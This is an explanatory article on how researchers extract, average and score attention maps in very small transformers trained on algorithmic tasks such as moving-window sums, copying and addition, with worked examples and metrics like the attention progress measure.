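# Reading attention patterns in tiny transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

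## What is an attention map, and why read it in a tiny transformer?

An attention map is a square table of numbers showing how strongly each position in a sequence draws on each of the others at one point inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between positions, so the map is an obvious thing to look at to learn how a model got its answer.

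It is hard to tell whether an attention map from a large language model is right, because nobody has a list of the words the model should have drawn on. Some researchers therefore train very small transformers on artificial tasks such as adding two numbers, copying a list or matching brackets. The rule of the task determines which symbols matter, so the researchers can compare the map with the rule.

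### The parts of a transformer

The transformer in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) is a good example because it is about as small as a transformer can be and still perform a task. The input is a string of whole numbers from 0 to 10 with plus signs mixed in. After every plus sign, the model must output the most recent even number. Given 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the next symbol should be 6.

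Each symbol is a token, and this model has a vocabulary of twelve tokens. Each place in the string is a position, and the model processes eight positions at a time, numbered 0 to 7. It stores a learned vector (a short list of numbers) for every token and another for every position. Each position starts with an embedding, which is the sum of its token's vector and its position's vector. These vectors have only two entries, so Mahajne and Moldwin could plot all 96 combinations of token and position as dots on a page.

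From then on each position carries a running vector, the residual stream. A layer consists of an attention step followed by a feed-forward block (usually called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

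$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. The attention step contains one or more heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights and its own map. The MLP applies the same small network to every position separately, so it can transform what a position already holds but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. At the end an output layer turns each position's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

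Because the model predicts the next token, a causal mask stops each position from reading later ones by setting their attention weights to zero. The position doing the reading is called the target position, and the positions it reads from are called source positions. In the example above, the final plus sign is the target, and the correct source is the 6 three places back.

### One row of the map, by hand

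A head begins by multiplying the vector $x_i$ at each position by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value. A position uses its query when it reads, and its key when other positions read from it. The value is what those others receive. The score between target $i$ and source $j$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key:

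$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Without the division, dot products would grow with the length of the vectors. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that very large scores push the next step into a range where the gradients, the signals that drive training, almost vanish.

That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

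$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The head multiplies each value $v_j$ by its weight $A_{ij}$ and adds up the results to get $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$. The sum stops at $i$ because of the causal mask.

Suppose the third position in a sequence has scores of 0, 2 and 0 for the three positions it can attend to. The exponentials are 1, about 7.39 and 1, which sum to 9.39. Dividing by that sum gives weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. If the values at the three positions were the single numbers 5, 8 and 3, the head would output roughly 7.15, which is close to 8 because the second position has most of the weight.

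The attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. Three equal scores give uniform attention, with a weight of one third each. The softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero, so copying cleanly from one position requires a score well above the others. With scores of 0, 4 and 0, the middle weight rises to 0.96.

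Those three weights form one row of an attention map, which has a row for every target position. For Mahajne and Moldwin's string, the map is an eight-by-eight grid that is blank above the diagonal. In the row of the last plus sign, the largest weight falls in the column of the 6. In the row of the earlier plus sign, which has only a 4 and a 1 before it, the largest weight falls on the 4. Because the vectors are two-dimensional, plots of them also show why. The plus sign's queries lie close to the keys of even numbers and far from those of odd numbers. Among the even numbers, later positions score higher, so the most recent one gets the largest weight.

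Some studies use linear attention, which omits the softmax, so weights can be negative and a row need not sum to 1. Gopalani and Hu (2025) used it for the main experiments in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* because they were studying why training stalls and wanted to rule out vanishing softmax gradients as a cause.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

Queries and keys have done their work once the weights exist. Everything after that depends on the values. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this split the basis of their account of attention, and most later work on small transformers has taken it over. Substituting the definitions into the formulas above shows that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only ever act together, as the product $W_Q^\top W_K$:

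$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The value matrix likewise acts only together with an output matrix $W_O$, which writes the result back into the residual stream. What target $i$ receives is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \left(W_O W_V\right) x_j$$

The first product belongs to the QK circuit, the weights that determine where the head attends, and the second belongs to the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there.

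An attention map shows what a head's QK circuit does, but not what its OV circuit does. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the circuits' independence with a thought experiment in which we run the model once, save every head's map, and run it again with the saved maps forced into place. In the second run, queries and keys have no influence, so only the effect of the OV circuits remains. We could also replace a head's OV circuit without changing that head's own map. A head that copies a digit, a head that copies only whether the digit is odd or even, and a head that writes nothing could therefore all have identical maps.

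So Mahajne and Moldwin had to check the copying separately. They coloured each point of the plane by the token the output layer would predict there, then plotted the embeddings and values on top. The plus sign's embedding already lies in the half of the plane where the output layer predicts even numbers. Adding the value that the head fetches from the 6 moves it into the region where the prediction is 6. If the model had given 4 and 6 the same value vector, the attention map would have looked just as good, but the answers would have been wrong.

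The split also limits what a single head can do. The QK circuit pairs a source with a target, and the OV circuit pairs a source with an output, but nothing in the head handles all three at once. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this type in some of the one-layer models they trained on ordinary text. The attention map for such a head would show "in" and "at" both attending to "keep", but would not reveal the errors.

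Attention maps are harder to interpret once a model has two layers. Before a second-layer head reads from a position, the first layer may have written information from other positions into the residual stream there. A large weight on that position then applies to all the information stored there, which may have little to do with the original input token.

### What counts as tiny

"Tiny" usually means one to three layers with a few heads in each, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. Mahajne and Moldwin's model has one layer and one head, and the layer sizes they list come to about 250 parameters (adjustable numbers). It trains in 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. The models in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), a study of networks that memorise their training examples long before they generalise, are more typical. The one-layer model with four heads has about 220,000 parameters, and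 the two-layer model has about 420,000. Elhage and colleagues' models are a borderline case. They have at most two layers, but typically twelve heads per layer and no MLPs, and they are trained on natural text, for which there are no known correct attention patterns to check the maps against.

Most of the tasks are exercises a programmer could solve in a few lines. The seven that Gopalani and Hu used are fairly representative.

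| Task | What the model must output | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | the input list again | the same place in the input |
| Reverse | the input list backwards | the mirror-image place |
| Moving-window sum | each number plus the one before it | two neighbouring inputs |
| Prefix sum | the running total | all inputs so far, or the current input and the previous total |
| Permutation | the list in an order given within the sequence | the place that the given index names |
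| Addition | the sum of two numbers of up to four digits | the digits in the same column, plus those that settle the carry |
| Histogram | how often each element occurs in the list | every place where that element occurs |

Both kinds of sum in the table are modular, so the model outputs the remainder after division by 17. Other common tasks are modular addition of two numbers and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the input is a row of bits, and the answer depends on whether three fixed positions contain an odd number of ones. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* uses 20 bits. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* (2025) trained single-head models with one or two layers to sort a list by swapping neighbours.

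### Why synthetic tasks suit the method

The main advantage of algorithmic tasks is that we know in advance which inputs each output depends on. In the moving-window sum, an input that begins 5, 9, 14 should give outputs that begin 5, 14, 6, since 9 + 14 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 17. The first output depends only on the first input, and each later output depends on the input at its own position and the one before it. Gopalani and Hu chose such tasks because they have a well-defined best solution, so the model's progress towards it can be measured at any point in training. The relevant inputs are also known in ordinary addition, where each digit of the answer depends on the two digits in its column and the carry from the column to the right.

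However, a task has a single expected attention map only if a single algorithm solves it. For example, a model can compute a running total by rereading every input at each step, or by adding the current input to the total it has just written. Both methods are correct, but they need different maps. Gopalani and Hu's model learned the second method.

Researchers can also generate as much data as they need. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 new sequences at every training step, so sequences almost never repeated and the model could not succeed by memorising them. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts ten billion distinct questions in five-digit addition alone. Other tasks are small enough to cover completely. The models in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) start from all 10,000 sums of two two-digit numbers,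 and the study then changes the format or the range of the numbers one step at a time. Neither approach is possible with text from the internet, where nobody controls which features vary together.

Tiny transformers also produce few attention maps. A model with one layer and one head produces one map per input, so a person can look at every map for a good sample of inputs and doesn't have to choose a head that happens to look tidy.

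A finding about a 250-parameter model may not apply to larger ones. Mahajne and Moldwin analysed a single trained model from a single random starting point, and they expect two dimensions to be too few for more complex rules. The sorting study includes a similar warning about deeper models and models with more heads. Tiny models are still a fair place to test a method of reading attention maps, because a method that fails when the correct answer is known deserves little trust when it isn't.

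### Two questions to ask of a map

Checking whether the map matches the algorithm requires writing down which source positions each target position should read from (the correct-source set) and seeing how much of the weight falls there. Mahajne and Moldwin's two plus signs can be checked at a glance, but most tasks need a score and some care in choosing which algorithm to write down.

Whether a match shows that the model uses the algorithm is a harder question, and people were debating it well before anyone applied it to toy arithmetic. Barez and colleagues recount that attention maps became a popular way to interpret language models in 2019, and that critics objected the same year that the weights might not explain the output. Elhage and colleagues take a middle position: a head that acts alone is easy to interpret from its map, but the maps of heads that feed into one another can badly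 mislead a reader. Maps can also mislead in simpler ways. A head with no information to retrieve may put its attention on the first position whatever token is there (an attention sink), and a head may attend to the right position but copy nothing useful from it.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) sensibly distinguishes observation from intervention. Looking at attention yields correlations, but to find out whether a head drives the behaviour, a researcher has to change the head and see whether the model's answers change.

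## How is an attention map taken from a model and read?

To take a map, the researcher runs the model once on a batch of sequences, stores the attention weights from each head in each layer after the softmax, and plots them with target positions as rows and source positions as columns. The sequences should include the correct output as well as the input, so that the single run gives every row of the map, including those where the model computes the later parts of its answer.

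### Getting the weights out

A researcher who has written a tiny transformer from scratch only has to save one variable, the attention weights. Standard software makes this harder, because the fast versions of attention don't keep the weights. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, the reference code for *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention* computes the weights, uses them to combine the values, and returns only the result.

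On a graphics processor, PyTorch can replace these steps with a fused kernel, a single routine that does them all. According to *Attention backends*, part of Hugging Face's documentation for its library of transformer models, basic attention holds the full table of weights in memory, while FlashAttention kernels work through it in small tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory. These kernels never store the complete table, so they can't return it. Tiling saves memory on long texts, since the full table for a sequence of 100,000 tokens would have ten billion weights per head. For a sequence of 20 tokens it has only 400, so the slower method is practical for tiny models. An early version of PyTorch's function had an option to return the weights, but the developers removed it before PyTorch 2.0 to keep the interface to the fused kernels simple.

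In Hugging Face's library, the slow method is called "eager". A user can load the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`, or switch a loaded model with `set_attn_implementation("eager")`, and then request the weights with `output_attentions=True`. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, this returns one array per layer with four dimensions: the sequence in the batch, the head, the target and the source. If the user sets `output_attentions=True` but leaves the model on PyTorch's built-in function, the library logs a warning and returns no weights.

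According to PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* documentation, the built-in attention layer returns its weights by default but averages them over all heads. If a layer has two heads, one putting all its weight on the previous position and the other on the first, the average is 0.5 on each position, which matches neither head. Setting `average_attn_weights=False` returns each head's weights separately.

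TransformerLens, a library for studying the inside of transformers, avoids most of this trouble. Its `run_with_cache` command runs the model and stores the internal values under fixed names. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists the first layer's maps as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` and the scores before the softmax as `blocks.0.attn.hook_attn_scores`. The scores are worth saving too, because they can be split into parts in a way that the attention weights can't.

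Two quick checks catch most extraction errors. Every row should sum to 1, and in a model with a causal mask, every entry above the diagonal should be zero. When a row doesn't sum to 1, the cause is often dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some weights to zero and scales up the rest. PyTorch's attention function applies dropout whenever it receives a nonzero dropout probability, even during evaluation.

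Nonzero weights above the diagonal mean the mask is wrong. Hugging Face describes the common mistake of supplying the mask as decimal numbers, with 1.0 for allowed positions and 0.0 for forbidden ones. The library adds these numbers to the scores, so the mask lowers a forbidden position's score by only 1 relative to an allowed position's. If the scores were otherwise equal, the forbidden position would still get about 0.37 times the weight of an allowed one. A model trained with this mask could look up the next token, and we would learn nothing from its maps about the algorithm we wanted to study.

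### Which row produced which token

Because the model predicts the next token, the row of the map that explains an output token is the row for the position just before it. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe a head in a one-layer model as attending from the current token to an earlier one and copying information that changes the probability of the next token.

Suppose a model has to copy the list 7 2 9 after a separator, so the full sequence is 7 2 9, the separator, then 7 2 9 again.

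| Target position | Token at that position | Token to output next | Correct source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | separator | 7 | position 0, which holds 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | position 1, which holds 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | position 2, which holds 9 |

Plots usually label each row with the input token at that position. In a correct map, the row labelled 7 has its weight on the 2. A reader who mistakes the label for the output will think the model is attending one position too far along.

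The opposite mistake is worse because it makes a bad explanation look good. If each digit in the second half attended to its own earlier copy, with 7 attending to 7 and 2 to 2, the plot would look like perfect copying, even though the head would only be retrieving digits the model had already written. Labeling each row with both its current token and the token the model must predict next prevents both mistakes.

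*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a three-layer model with two heads per layer. The model starts from one number, multiplies it by the next input, adds 1, takes the remainder after division by 50, and repeats this for each further input. Before answering, it passes through six positions that hold continuous vectors instead of ordinary tokens, then reaches a marker just before the answer. The model computes the answer at the marker, so the marker's row is the one to read. The answer token's row comes too late to explain the answer. In the marker's row, several heads put a large weight on the last input, and Liang and Pan confirmed with interventions that the last input reaches the marker by this fairly direct route.

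### When averaging over inputs is safe

One map might be a fluke, so researchers often average the maps from many inputs. The mean map over $N$ inputs is

$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} A^{(n)}_{ij}$$

A mean map works well if every input has the same format and the position of the correct source depends only on the position of the target. Reversing lists of a fixed length meets these conditions, and so does five-digit addition if we write every number with leading zeros, because the units digits then always fall in the same two columns. Without the zeros, the units digits of 7 + 12 and 345 + 6 are in different places, so a mean map would mix units digits with other digits.

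Averaging attention maps over inputs hides a head's pattern when the source position changes from input to input. Suppose the source is equally likely to be at any of ten positions, and the head puts nearly all its weight on the correct one every time. Each position is the source in a tenth of the inputs, so the mean map shows about 0.1 everywhere. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the ten positions on every input, without locating the source, would produce the same mean map.

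We can distinguish these two heads by their entropy, which measures how spread out a set of weights is. For a row with weights $a_j$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, which is 0 if one weight is 1 and about 2.30 if ten weights are equal. We can either average the entropies of each input's row or average the rows first and take the entropy of the result. For the head that always attends to the source, the first method gives nearly 0 and the second gives about 2.30. For the head with uniform attention, both give 2.30. The entropy of the mean row is never below the mean of the entropies, and they are equal only if every input has the same row. A large gap is therefore a good sign that the average has blended different maps.

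A mean map can also show a pattern that no individual map contains. In Mahajne and Moldwin's task, the model has to find the most recent even number when it reaches a plus sign. If all numbers from 0 to 10 are equally likely and no other plus sign gets in the way, that number is one place back with probability 6/11 (about 0.55), two places back with probability 0.25, and three places back with probability 0.11. A head that solved the task perfectly would therefore have a mean row that fades smoothly with distance. It would look like a head that prefers recent tokens, whether or not they are even numbers.

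The remedy is to align the maps by role before averaging. Instead of numbering the source positions, we label each one by its part in the task. In the string 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, with the last plus sign as the target, the 6 is the most recent even number, the two 4s are earlier even numbers, the 1, 9 and 5 are odd numbers, and there are two plus signs. We add up the weight on each role within each input and only then average:

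$$\bar{A}_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{j \in R_n(r)} A^{(n)}_{t_n j}$$

Here $t_n$ is the target position in input $n$, and $R_n(r)$ is the set of positions with role $r$ in that input. In the example with ten possible positions, the mean weight on the role "correct source" would now be near 1 for the head that finds the source and 0.1 for the head that doesn't.

A role that covers more positions gets more total weight under uniform attention. For the eight positions above, the odd numbers would get 3/8 of the weight and the correct source only 1/8, so each total needs comparing with that baseline. Choosing the roles also involves guessing what the head does. A head that always attended to the token just after the most recent even number would split its weight between odd numbers and plus signs across examples, and the role averages would not reveal the rule. It helps to look at a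 dozen or so individual maps before choosing the roles.

### Common shapes and what they suggest

Many maps have one of a few simple shapes. Each shape suggests a type of routing but can also arise for reasons that have little to do with the algorithm.

| Shape | What it suggests | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Each position reads from itself | The head has nothing to fetch from elsewhere |
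| Offset diagonal | Each position reads from a fixed number of places back | The head searches by content, but the test inputs always put that content at the same distance |
| Staircase | A few neighbouring targets share a source, and the next few move on to another, for example from one digit column to the next in addition | The head reads from the latest separator, and separators come at regular intervals |
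| Vertical stripe | Every target needs the same source, such as a token that names the operation | The column is an attention sink |
| Block | One segment reads from another, such as the output from the input | Padding or a mask hides the other segments |
| Flat | The head averages or counts over everything it can see | The head has learned nothing, or the plot is a mean of many sharp maps |

The causal mask distorts all of these. The first position can only attend to itself, so its weight is always 1. The second position has only two sources, so one of them must get at least half the weight. Under uniform attention, each visible cell in the row at position $i$ (counting from 0) has a weight of $1/(i+1)$, so the top of the plot is bright and the bottom is dim even though the head has no preference among positions.

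The mask can create something that looks like an attention sink. In a flat map with eight positions, the first column sums to $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8}$, or about 2.72, and the last sums to 0.125. Multiplying each row by its number of unmasked positions removes the effect, because every unmasked cell of a flat map then equals 1.

A head can do useful computation even if its attention map is flat, with no bright cells. When attention is uniform, the head outputs the average of the value vectors, which can encode the fraction of positions that hold each token. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, found that some small transformers build this kind of histogram to decide which symbol is in the majority.

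Diagonals are ambiguous for a different reason. A head that attends to its own position might be usefully transforming the token's information, or it might be deleting it. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose OV circuits seem to write back the negative of what they read. They suggest these heads may be deleting information from the residual stream to make room for more.

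Offset diagonals are probably the easiest pattern to over-interpret. In the copying example above, the rule "read from three places back" gives the correct source in every row. The rule "find the earlier copy of the current token and read from the position after it" also gives the correct source from the second output digit on. We can't tell the two rules apart if every list has three different digits. With lists of five different digits, the first rule would still point three places back, but the second would point five places back.

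### Place or content?

For a head in the first layer, the weights themselves can answer this question. The vector entering that layer is the sum of a token vector $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$, so if we write $M$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$, the score between target $i$ and source $j$ splits into four terms:

$$\sqrt{d_k}\; s_{ij} = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

In each term, the target's part comes first and the source's part second. The token-token term depends only on which tokens are at the two positions. The position-position term depends only on where the two positions are, so it is the same for every input. The token-position term lets the target's token determine which position the target reads from, which would suit a model that has to follow an index such as "take the third element". The position-token term lets the target's position determine which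 tokens it reads from, which would be useful if, for example, only the last position needs to find the separator.

Every term comes from a table that we can calculate without running the model. Mahajne and Moldwin's model has 12 tokens and 8 positions, so the four tables have 144, 96, 96 and 64 entries, or 400 in total. Huang and colleagues start from the same split when they convert trained transformers into readable programs.

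Suppose the target is a plus sign and the sources are 4, 7 and 6, in that order. We ignore the plus sign's own position. The scores are invented to show how the terms combine and already include the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| | 4 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-token score | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Position-position score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total score | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attention weight | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

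The token-token scores alone would give the 4 and the 6 a weight of 0.49 each. The position-position scores alone would give the 6 a weight of 0.67 and the 7 a weight of 0.24, even though the 7 is odd. The head needs both terms to find the most recent even number, so it selects by both position and content. The two terms add in the score, but the softmax turns sums into products, so the final weight of 0.87 can't be divided the same way into a token share and a position share.

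Adding the same constant to every score in a row doesn't change the attention weights, so we should subtract each term's average over the visible sources before comparing the terms.

Some of the shapes above correspond to simple tables. If the position-position table is high only where the two positions are equal, and the other terms are negligible, the map is a diagonal. If it is instead high where the source comes one place before the target, the diagonal is shifted by one. Scores that depend only on the source's position give vertical stripes, and scores of zero give a flat map. A token-token table that is high where the two tokens are equal gives no fixed shape, because the head attends to every visible copy of the current token, wherever the copies are.

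The split assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, as GPT-2 does. Many newer language models handle position differently. Most transformers also have a layer-normalisation step that rescales the vector before attention. The amount of rescaling depends on the token and position together, so the terms don't separate exactly. Huang and colleagues found that replacing this step with a fixed linear one tended to leave behaviour almost unchanged in models that also worked on sequences longer than those in training, but this may not hold for other models.

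Attention scores are much harder to break down in deeper layers. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the residual stream after the first layer has the original token and position parts, two more parts for each head, and one for the MLP. With four heads that makes 11 parts, so a second-layer head's score has 121 terms instead of four. The MLP also mixes everything it receives, so its part is neither a token part nor a position part.

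A cruder test that works at any depth is to change the tokens while keeping the format the same, then keep the relevant token and move it. The head is selecting by position if the bright cells stay where they were in both cases, and by content if they follow the token when it moves. Mahajne and Moldwin's head would use both, because its weight would follow an even number to a new position, but only if no later even number appeared.

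## How is a map compared with the algorithm the task requires?

We can easily program a score for how much of a map's weight falls on the correct source positions. It is harder to find a score that distinguishes useful maps from useless ones, and the result always depends on which algorithm we compare the map with.

The moving-window sum makes a good test case because no output has more than two correct sources. Gopalani and Hu gave their model 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and a separator, and trained it to continue with 16 outputs:

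$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

If we count positions from 1, input $x_i$ is at position $i$ and the separator is at position 17. The model predicts each output one position before it appears, so the target position for $y_i$ is $16 + i$. For the fifth output, the target is position 21, which holds the fourth output, and the correct sources are positions 4 and 5.

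### From a program to a predicted map

You can find the sources for a sum of two neighbours without special tools, but for sorting or bracket matching it is safer to write the algorithm as a program and read the sources off that. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small programming language for transformers. A RASP program works on whole sequences at once, such as the tokens or their indices. Operations that treat every position separately, such as adding 1 or taking a remainder, correspond to the MLP. Information moves between positions only through a pair of operations called select and aggregate.

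- `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals". It returns a table that marks, for each target, the sources that pass the comparison.
- `aggregate` takes that table and a sequence of values. For each target, it returns the average of the values at the marked sources.

Because `aggregate` takes a plain average, every marked source gets the same weight and every other source gets none. We therefore get the predicted map by dividing each row of the table by the number of marks in it. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) identifies this weighting as average hard attention, an idealised version of the softmax.

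For the moving-window sum, each target has to read from 16 and 17 places back:

`window = select(indices, indices-16, ==) or select(indices, indices-17, ==)`

With only three inputs, the distances shrink to 3 and 4. For the inputs 5, 9 and 14, the program gives this map:

| Target position | Token there | Weight on 5 | Weight on 9 | Weight on 14 | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | separator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
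| 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 7 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11.5 | 6 |

The separator has only one source because there is no position four places before it. To turn the averages into outputs, the program multiplies each one by its number of sources and takes the remainder. In the last row, 11.5 × 2 is 23, which leaves a remainder of 6. A trained transformer would have to do this part in its MLP, and the map shows none of it.

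The program selects nothing at the input positions, but a softmax head must still put its weight somewhere in those rows, so we should ignore them when we compare the maps. RASP also has no causal mask, because Weiss and colleagues designed it for transformer encoders, in which every position can read every other. A program for a causal model must therefore avoid selecting later positions, as this one does.

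### Training models towards the predicted maps

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to match the maps predicted by their programs. To the usual training loss they added the mean squared difference between each head's weights and the predicted ones, multiplied by 100 because it was small. They trained one model on each of three tasks. The sorting model got 99.0% of output tokens right with an alphabet of 52 symbols. The model that listed distinct tokens by frequency and the model that counted how many distinct tokens are exactly as frequent as each token both reached 99.9%. The models' maps looked much like the predictions.

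These results show that a transformer can run the programs, but the penalty pushed the models towards them. Weiss and colleagues also trained models without the penalty on eight tasks, giving each model the number of layers and heads that its program needed. The best of four runs reached at least 96% accuracy on every task, but Weiss and colleagues marked the attention as a full match on only one task, counting how often each token occurs in a sequence that begins with a special marker. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model has the predicted map.

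They judged the matches by looking at plots. Later work also uses RASP. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs into transformers to get networks with a known algorithm, while Huang and colleagues turn trained transformers into programs. But to compare many maps, or one map at many points in training, we need a numerical score instead of a visual judgment.

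### The correct-source set and the APM

The usual approach is to keep the marked pairs from the predicted map and drop the exact weights. These pairs of target and source positions form the correct-source set, Ω. For the moving-window sum, it has 31 members:

$$\Omega = \{(17, 1)\} \cup \{(16+i,\, i-1),\ (16+i,\, i) : 2 \le i \le 16\}$$

Gopalani and Hu define the attention progress measure (APM) as the share of total attention weight that falls on these pairs:

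$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in \Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

The score uses absolute values because the model has linear attention, where weights can be negative. Suppose a target gives 0.5 to each of its two correct sources, 0.6 to one wrong position and −0.6 to another. With signed weights, the wrong positions would cancel and the score would be 1. With absolute values, the score is 1.0/2.2, or about 0.45, which reflects the weight on the wrong positions. However, the score ignores signs, so a head that subtracts one source from the other scores as well as a head that adds them.

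With softmax attention, the absolute values have no effect and each row sums to 1, so the APM is the weight on the correct sources, averaged over the included rows. The average should include only the rows that compute outputs, because also counting the 16 rows for the input positions would give a perfect softmax map a score of only 0.5. With linear attention, rows can have different totals, so a row with large weights would dominate the score. Computing the share for each row before averaging avoids this.

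Gopalani and Hu average the APM over a random batch of sequences. In the moving-window sum, Ω is the same for every sequence, but in many tasks it isn't. When the model has to rearrange a list in an order given within the sequence, that order determines the correct sources, so we need a new Ω for every input. Gopalani and Hu's model for this task has two layers, and each needs its own Ω. In the first layer, a position that holds an index such as 3 attends to the third element of the list. In the second layer, the output's target position attends to the position of the index, where the first layer has stored the right element. If we scored the second layer on attention to the original list, it would fail even though the model works.

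### What would chance give?

Whether an APM of 0.3 is good depends on how many positions the target can attend to. At position 21, uniform attention would put 2/21 (about 0.10) of its weight on the two correct sources. This baseline changes from row to row, since the first output has one source among 17 visible positions and the last has two among 32. It averages about 0.08 over all 16 outputs. Gopalani and Hu's trained model ended near 0.8, about ten times the baseline.

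Uniform attention is a weak baseline. A head that had learned only to read from the input list, regardless of which element it needed, would average about 0.12. A stricter test is to shift Ω by one position and score the same map again. If the head scores nearly as well with the wrong Ω as with the right one, it is attending to the right region without singling out the sources.

Comparing scores between sequences of different lengths is also risky. If a source's score before the softmax is higher than the scores of $K$ other positions by at least Δ, then, as *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) shows, its weight is at least

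$$\frac{1}{1 + K e^{-\Delta}}$$

If the source's score is 4 higher than every other position's, the source gets a weight of 0.73 when there are 20 other positions but only 0.35 when there are 100, even though the score difference is the same. Subtracting the chance baseline doesn't remove this effect, so comparisons across lengths should include the score difference as well as the final weights.

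### Maps that fool the score

The APM adds up the weight on all correct sources, so we can't tell from it whether any of them is missing. The table shows four possible rows for the fifth output. In each one, the rest of the weight is spread evenly over the other 19 positions.

| Weight on position 4 | Weight on position 5 | Share on correct sources | Are the two highest weights on positions 4 and 5? | Distance from the predicted row |
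|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | no, all tie | 0.90 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | yes | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | no | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | yes | 0.70 |

A row with 0.40 on each source has the same share as a row with 0.80 on one source, but only the first can give the sum. Gopalani and Hu draw the inputs independently, and no earlier output depends on $x_5$. A one-layer, one-head model that never reads position 5 will therefore be right about one time in 16, because the 16 possible values are equally likely.

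*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses this problem with two measures. In its task, the model must attend to two key clauses at each step. The first measure is the share of attention that falls on neither clause, and the second is how unevenly the rest is split between them. For most purposes, it is enough to report the smaller of the two source weights, which is 0.40 in the good row and 0 in the bad one.

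Another option is to compare the whole row with the predicted one. The last column of the table gives the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows. It is 0 if the rows are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) used this distance to show that a trained model's attention was almost uniform. The measure is somewhat too strict. If the prediction is 0.5 on each of two sources, a head with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is at a distance of 0.2, even though it attends only to the correct sources and later layers may be able to handle the imbalance.

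A highest-weight test checks only whether the largest weight falls on a correct source. It is popular because it needs no threshold, but it is too easy to pass. The first output of the moving-window sum has a single source, position 1. A head that gave that source a weight of 0.30 and each of the other 16 visible positions about 0.044 would pass, even though 70% of its weight is on irrelevant positions. A head that gave 0.30 to the source and 0.29 to one wrong position would also pass. The test is even weaker for an output with two sources. Unless we require both sources to rank at the top, the row with 0.80 on position 4 and nothing on position 5 would pass too.

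*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) defines a useful score for this comparison, the attention gap. In the paper's main task, a model decides whether a string contains a particular symbol, and the gap is the weight on that symbol minus the largest weight on any other. The gap would be about 0.26 for the head with 0.3 on the source and the rest spread out, but 0.01 for the head with a close runner-up. With two sources, we could subtract the largest weight elsewhere from the smaller source weight.

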